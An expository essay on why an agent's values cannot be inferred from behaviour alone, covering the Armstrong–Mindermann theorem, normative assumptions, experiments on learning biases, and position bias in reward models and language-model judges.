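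Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner that turns R into π. To prove this, let p be the planner that ignores its input and always produces π. Then p(R) = π for every R, so the agent's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

Even when the planner is known, behaviour leaves some features of a reward function open. For example, adding ten to the value of every option changes no choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows more generally that a noisy agent's behaviour determines its rewards only up to an added amount that depends on the agent's state. This is fairly harmless as long as the agent's circumstances stay the same, because the ranking of its options doesn't change. If the planner is also unknown, every ranking of the options is consistent with the agent's behaviour.

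The consequences could be serious when an AI system acts on someone's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about systems that don't know which reward function is the right one. Whatever such a system does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half as much as the worst possible mistake would. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

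### The agent that always goes left

The planner in the proof is contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann also give three pairs, which they call degenerate, that fit any policy. The table shows these pairs for an agent that always goes left.

| Explanation | Reward for going left | Reward for going right | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| It values going left | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
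| It has a fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Goes left whatever the rewards are |
| It acts against its own interests | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |

All three predict the same behaviour, but they have different implications for how to help the agent. If it values going left, we should carry it to the left. If it has a fixed habit, the side doesn't matter to it. If its planner works against its interests, it goes left because going left is bad for it, and we should carry it to the right.

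Swapping x and y between the sides rules out a stable preference for x as the source of the agent's choices, because an agent choosing on that basis would follow x to the other side, and this agent doesn't. The agent could still have a preference for x that is too weak to affect its choices. The swap also can't show whether the agent values the left, because none of the three explanations depends on x or y.

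Other experiments, such as the lever that darkens the maze, seem to separate values from biases better, but they still depend on an assumption. If the mouse learns to press the lever, most of us would say that it values darkness. But pressing the lever is also part of its policy, and the theorem applies to the whole policy, so an elaborate enough habit could also explain the lever pressing. We reject that explanation because we assume that an animal that finds a new way to reach the same outcome is probably pursuing that outcome. This assumption seems reasonable, but the mouse's behaviour can't prove it.

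### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Preferring the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends, does not rule out the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The degenerate pairs need only a few more lines of code than the policy, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does", so they are among the simplest pairs that fit.

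Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a description of a person's values and biases that we would find reasonable is more complex. It would have to state how large each bias is and where it applies. In one experiment they cite, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The description would also have to include many judgements about what counts as a mistake, and the policy doesn't contain those judgements.

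A second argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we take any sensible pair of planner and reward function, reverse the sign of every reward, and make the planner pursue the lowest reward instead of the highest, the behaviour stays the same and the program is only slightly longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite, even if we count the program's running time as well as its length.

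The conjecture is less convincing for a small choice test than for a whole person. Suppose a subject chooses between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500. The shortest description of its choices may consist of 500 values and one number for its side bias. The sensible explanation is then about as simple as the degenerate ones, so simplicity doesn't favour either kind.

### Assumptions that close the gap

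Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what somebody else wants. The table lists some candidates, including several that other researchers have proposed.

| Assumption | What it implies about the always-left agent | Objection |
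|---|---|---|
| The agent takes better actions more often | It values going left | Every stable habit becomes a value |
| The agent has a side bias, and we know its form | Going left is no evidence of what it values | We have decided in advance that it doesn't value the left, and may have the wrong form |
| The agent plans in the same way in similar tasks | Its behaviour elsewhere is relevant | Biases can differ between tasks, and reversed rewards still fit |
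| The agent is close to optimal | It isn't acting against its own interests | It may be far from optimal where its bias is strong |
| We know the agent's rewards in some tasks | Those tasks can reveal a habit of going left | The knowledge can't come from choices alone |
| People judge correctly what is rational | It depends on who is judging | Judgements vary between and within cultures |
| The agent's internal workings show what it is pursuing | They may show whether it evaluates the left | We have to know what the internal signals mean |

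In animal research, we can often know some of the rewards. If a hungry mouse keeps going left when bedding is on the left and millet is on the right, we can reasonably infer that it has a habit of going left, because we know from biology that mice need food. We can then allow for that habit when the mouse chooses between two unfamiliar foods. This works only if the habit is equally strong in both tests.

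Asking people to sort their own values from their biases can itself produce biased answers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people judge their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. An experimenter who uses these judgements to correct for position bias may therefore introduce another order effect.

A poker game illustrates the option of looking inside the agent. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing so confidently that he may have an even better one. She stays in the game. She may want to win money and think her cards are good enough, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. These opposite motives lead to the same move. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But we would have to be sure that a variable labelled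 as her chance of winning actually represented that. Researchers face the same problem when they interpret activity in a brain or a language model.

### Learning the bias from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a system could learn an agent's planner instead of assuming one. The paper gives the example of a student who underestimates the work a paper requires, starts it a month early expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A system that instead assumed the student overvalues immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

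The simulated agents moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were optimal, while others overvalued nearby rewards, misjudged risks or planned only a few steps ahead. Half of them also chose with random noise. A neural network inferred the rewards from the agents' behaviour. The researchers then calculated what share of the maximum reward a perfect planner would earn using the inferred rewards.

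| How the system modelled the agent | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed it was optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed it was Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned its planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned its planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learned its planner with no such starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but only when combined with one of the assumptions in the earlier table. The version without a starting point learned almost nothing about the rewards, yet it correctly predicted 72% of an optimal agent's moves in new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. A model can therefore predict choices well and still be wrong about what the agent values.

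Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed because a neural network is an imprecise planner. With an optimal agent, an exact planner scored 98.1%, and the network that learned from known rewards scored 86.9%. But the exact planner's score fell to 8.7% when the agent's choices were noisy, so its precision helped only when its assumptions were nearly right. All the agents were simulated and none had a side bias, so we don't know how well the method would separate a person's values from a habit of choosing the first option.

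### How much harm does a wrong assumption do?

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters how wrong a model can be before the values inferred from it become misleading. Skalse and Abate studied rewards inferred under the Boltzmann assumption from an agent that takes every action at least occasionally. They proved that these rewards are guaranteed to recommend the right actions only if the agent takes the best action most often in every situation.

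A side bias can break this condition. Suppose a subject values x one unit more than y. With a side bias of 0.5 towards the left, it chooses x 82% of the time on the left and 62% on the right. The system correctly infers that x is better in both places, though it misjudges the size of the advantage. With a side bias of 2, the subject chooses x 95% of the time on the left but only 27% on the right, so when x is on the right, the system wrongly infers that y is better.

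Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They show that small biases can cause arbitrarily large errors if they are designed to, but that under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred rewards grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of behaviour. Better models would then reliably lead to better inferences. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude instead that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards. They object that Hong and Bhatia measure the numerical distance between two reward functions, which can be tiny even when the two rank everything in opposite orders.

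Side bias can cause only a small error in estimated values and still reverse the inferred preference. Suppose x is always on the left, the subject values it at 0.1 less than y, and its side bias adds 0.2 to the option on the left. The system estimates that x is worth 0.1 more than y. The error is only 0.2, the size of the bias, but the system concludes that the subject prefers x. This does the subject little harm in a single choice between two snacks, but it could do much more if the system made the same choice thousands of times.

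A bias interferes less with inferring an agent's values if we know what the bias is. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares reward inference for several kinds of irrational agents and finds that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harms inference far more than the irrationality itself does. Some kinds of irrationality even improve inference, and a known side bias could too. For example, we might know that a subject always picks the side with the higher total value, and that going left is itself worth three units to it. If it goes right to get x when y is on the left, then x must be worth at least three units more to it than y. The same choice by an unbiased subject would show only that it likes x more.

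The system may also be wrong about which options the agent considered. If someone orders the first dish on a menu without reading further, a system that assumes she read the whole menu will wrongly treat her choice as evidence that she prefers that dish to all the others. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a worst case in which this kind of error leads a robot to infer nearly the opposite of what the person wants.

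An agent's values are also harder to infer while it is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes only that the agent's average mistake becomes negligible in the long run. Under that assumption, the agent's choices reveal which action it prefers in each situation, but not how it ranks the others. To learn more, we need a further assumption such as Boltzmann rationality, which a subject with a side bias may not satisfy.

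### Position bias in reward models

Developers make a similar inference when they build reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. They collect judgements about which of two replies is better and train the reward model to score the preferred replies higher. The inferred values are those of the people or AI systems that made the judgements.

*One Bias After Another* reports position bias in all five of the reward models it tested. Besides using lettered questions, the researchers listed the possible answers within a sentence and compared each model's accuracy when the correct answer came first and when it came last. On school mathematics, the gap was 37.2 percentage points for DeBERTa, an older model, and between 4.4 and 24.3 points for the four newer ones. DeBERTa favoured the last answer, while the newer models favoured the first.

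The gap also depended on the subject. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models, had the 24.3-point gap in mathematics but a gap of only 1.8 points on a broad set of academic questions. When the researchers removed the internal patterns associated with position, its gap in mathematics fell only to 19.1 points.

The reward models scored one reply at a time, so the bias concerned where an answer appeared in the question, not which of two replies came first. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the bias came from people or AI judges who favoured one side. The researchers also didn't examine whether language models trained with these reward models acquire the bias.

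Judges can still introduce a position bias of their own. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) had language models judge pairs of replies with a known preferred reply. On one set of pairs, DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek has since replaced, picked the preferred reply 39% of the time when it came first and 93% of the time when it came second. If the preferred reply comes first in half the pairs, the model picks the second reply about 77% of the time.

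Suppose a developer uses this judge to compare replies from an old model and a new one, and always lists the new model's reply second. Even if people would prefer each model's replies half the time, the judge will pick the new model's about 77% of the time. A reward model trained on these judgements could learn to favour the new model's style, because it sees the replies without their positions. The developer can prevent this by showing the judge every pair in both orders.
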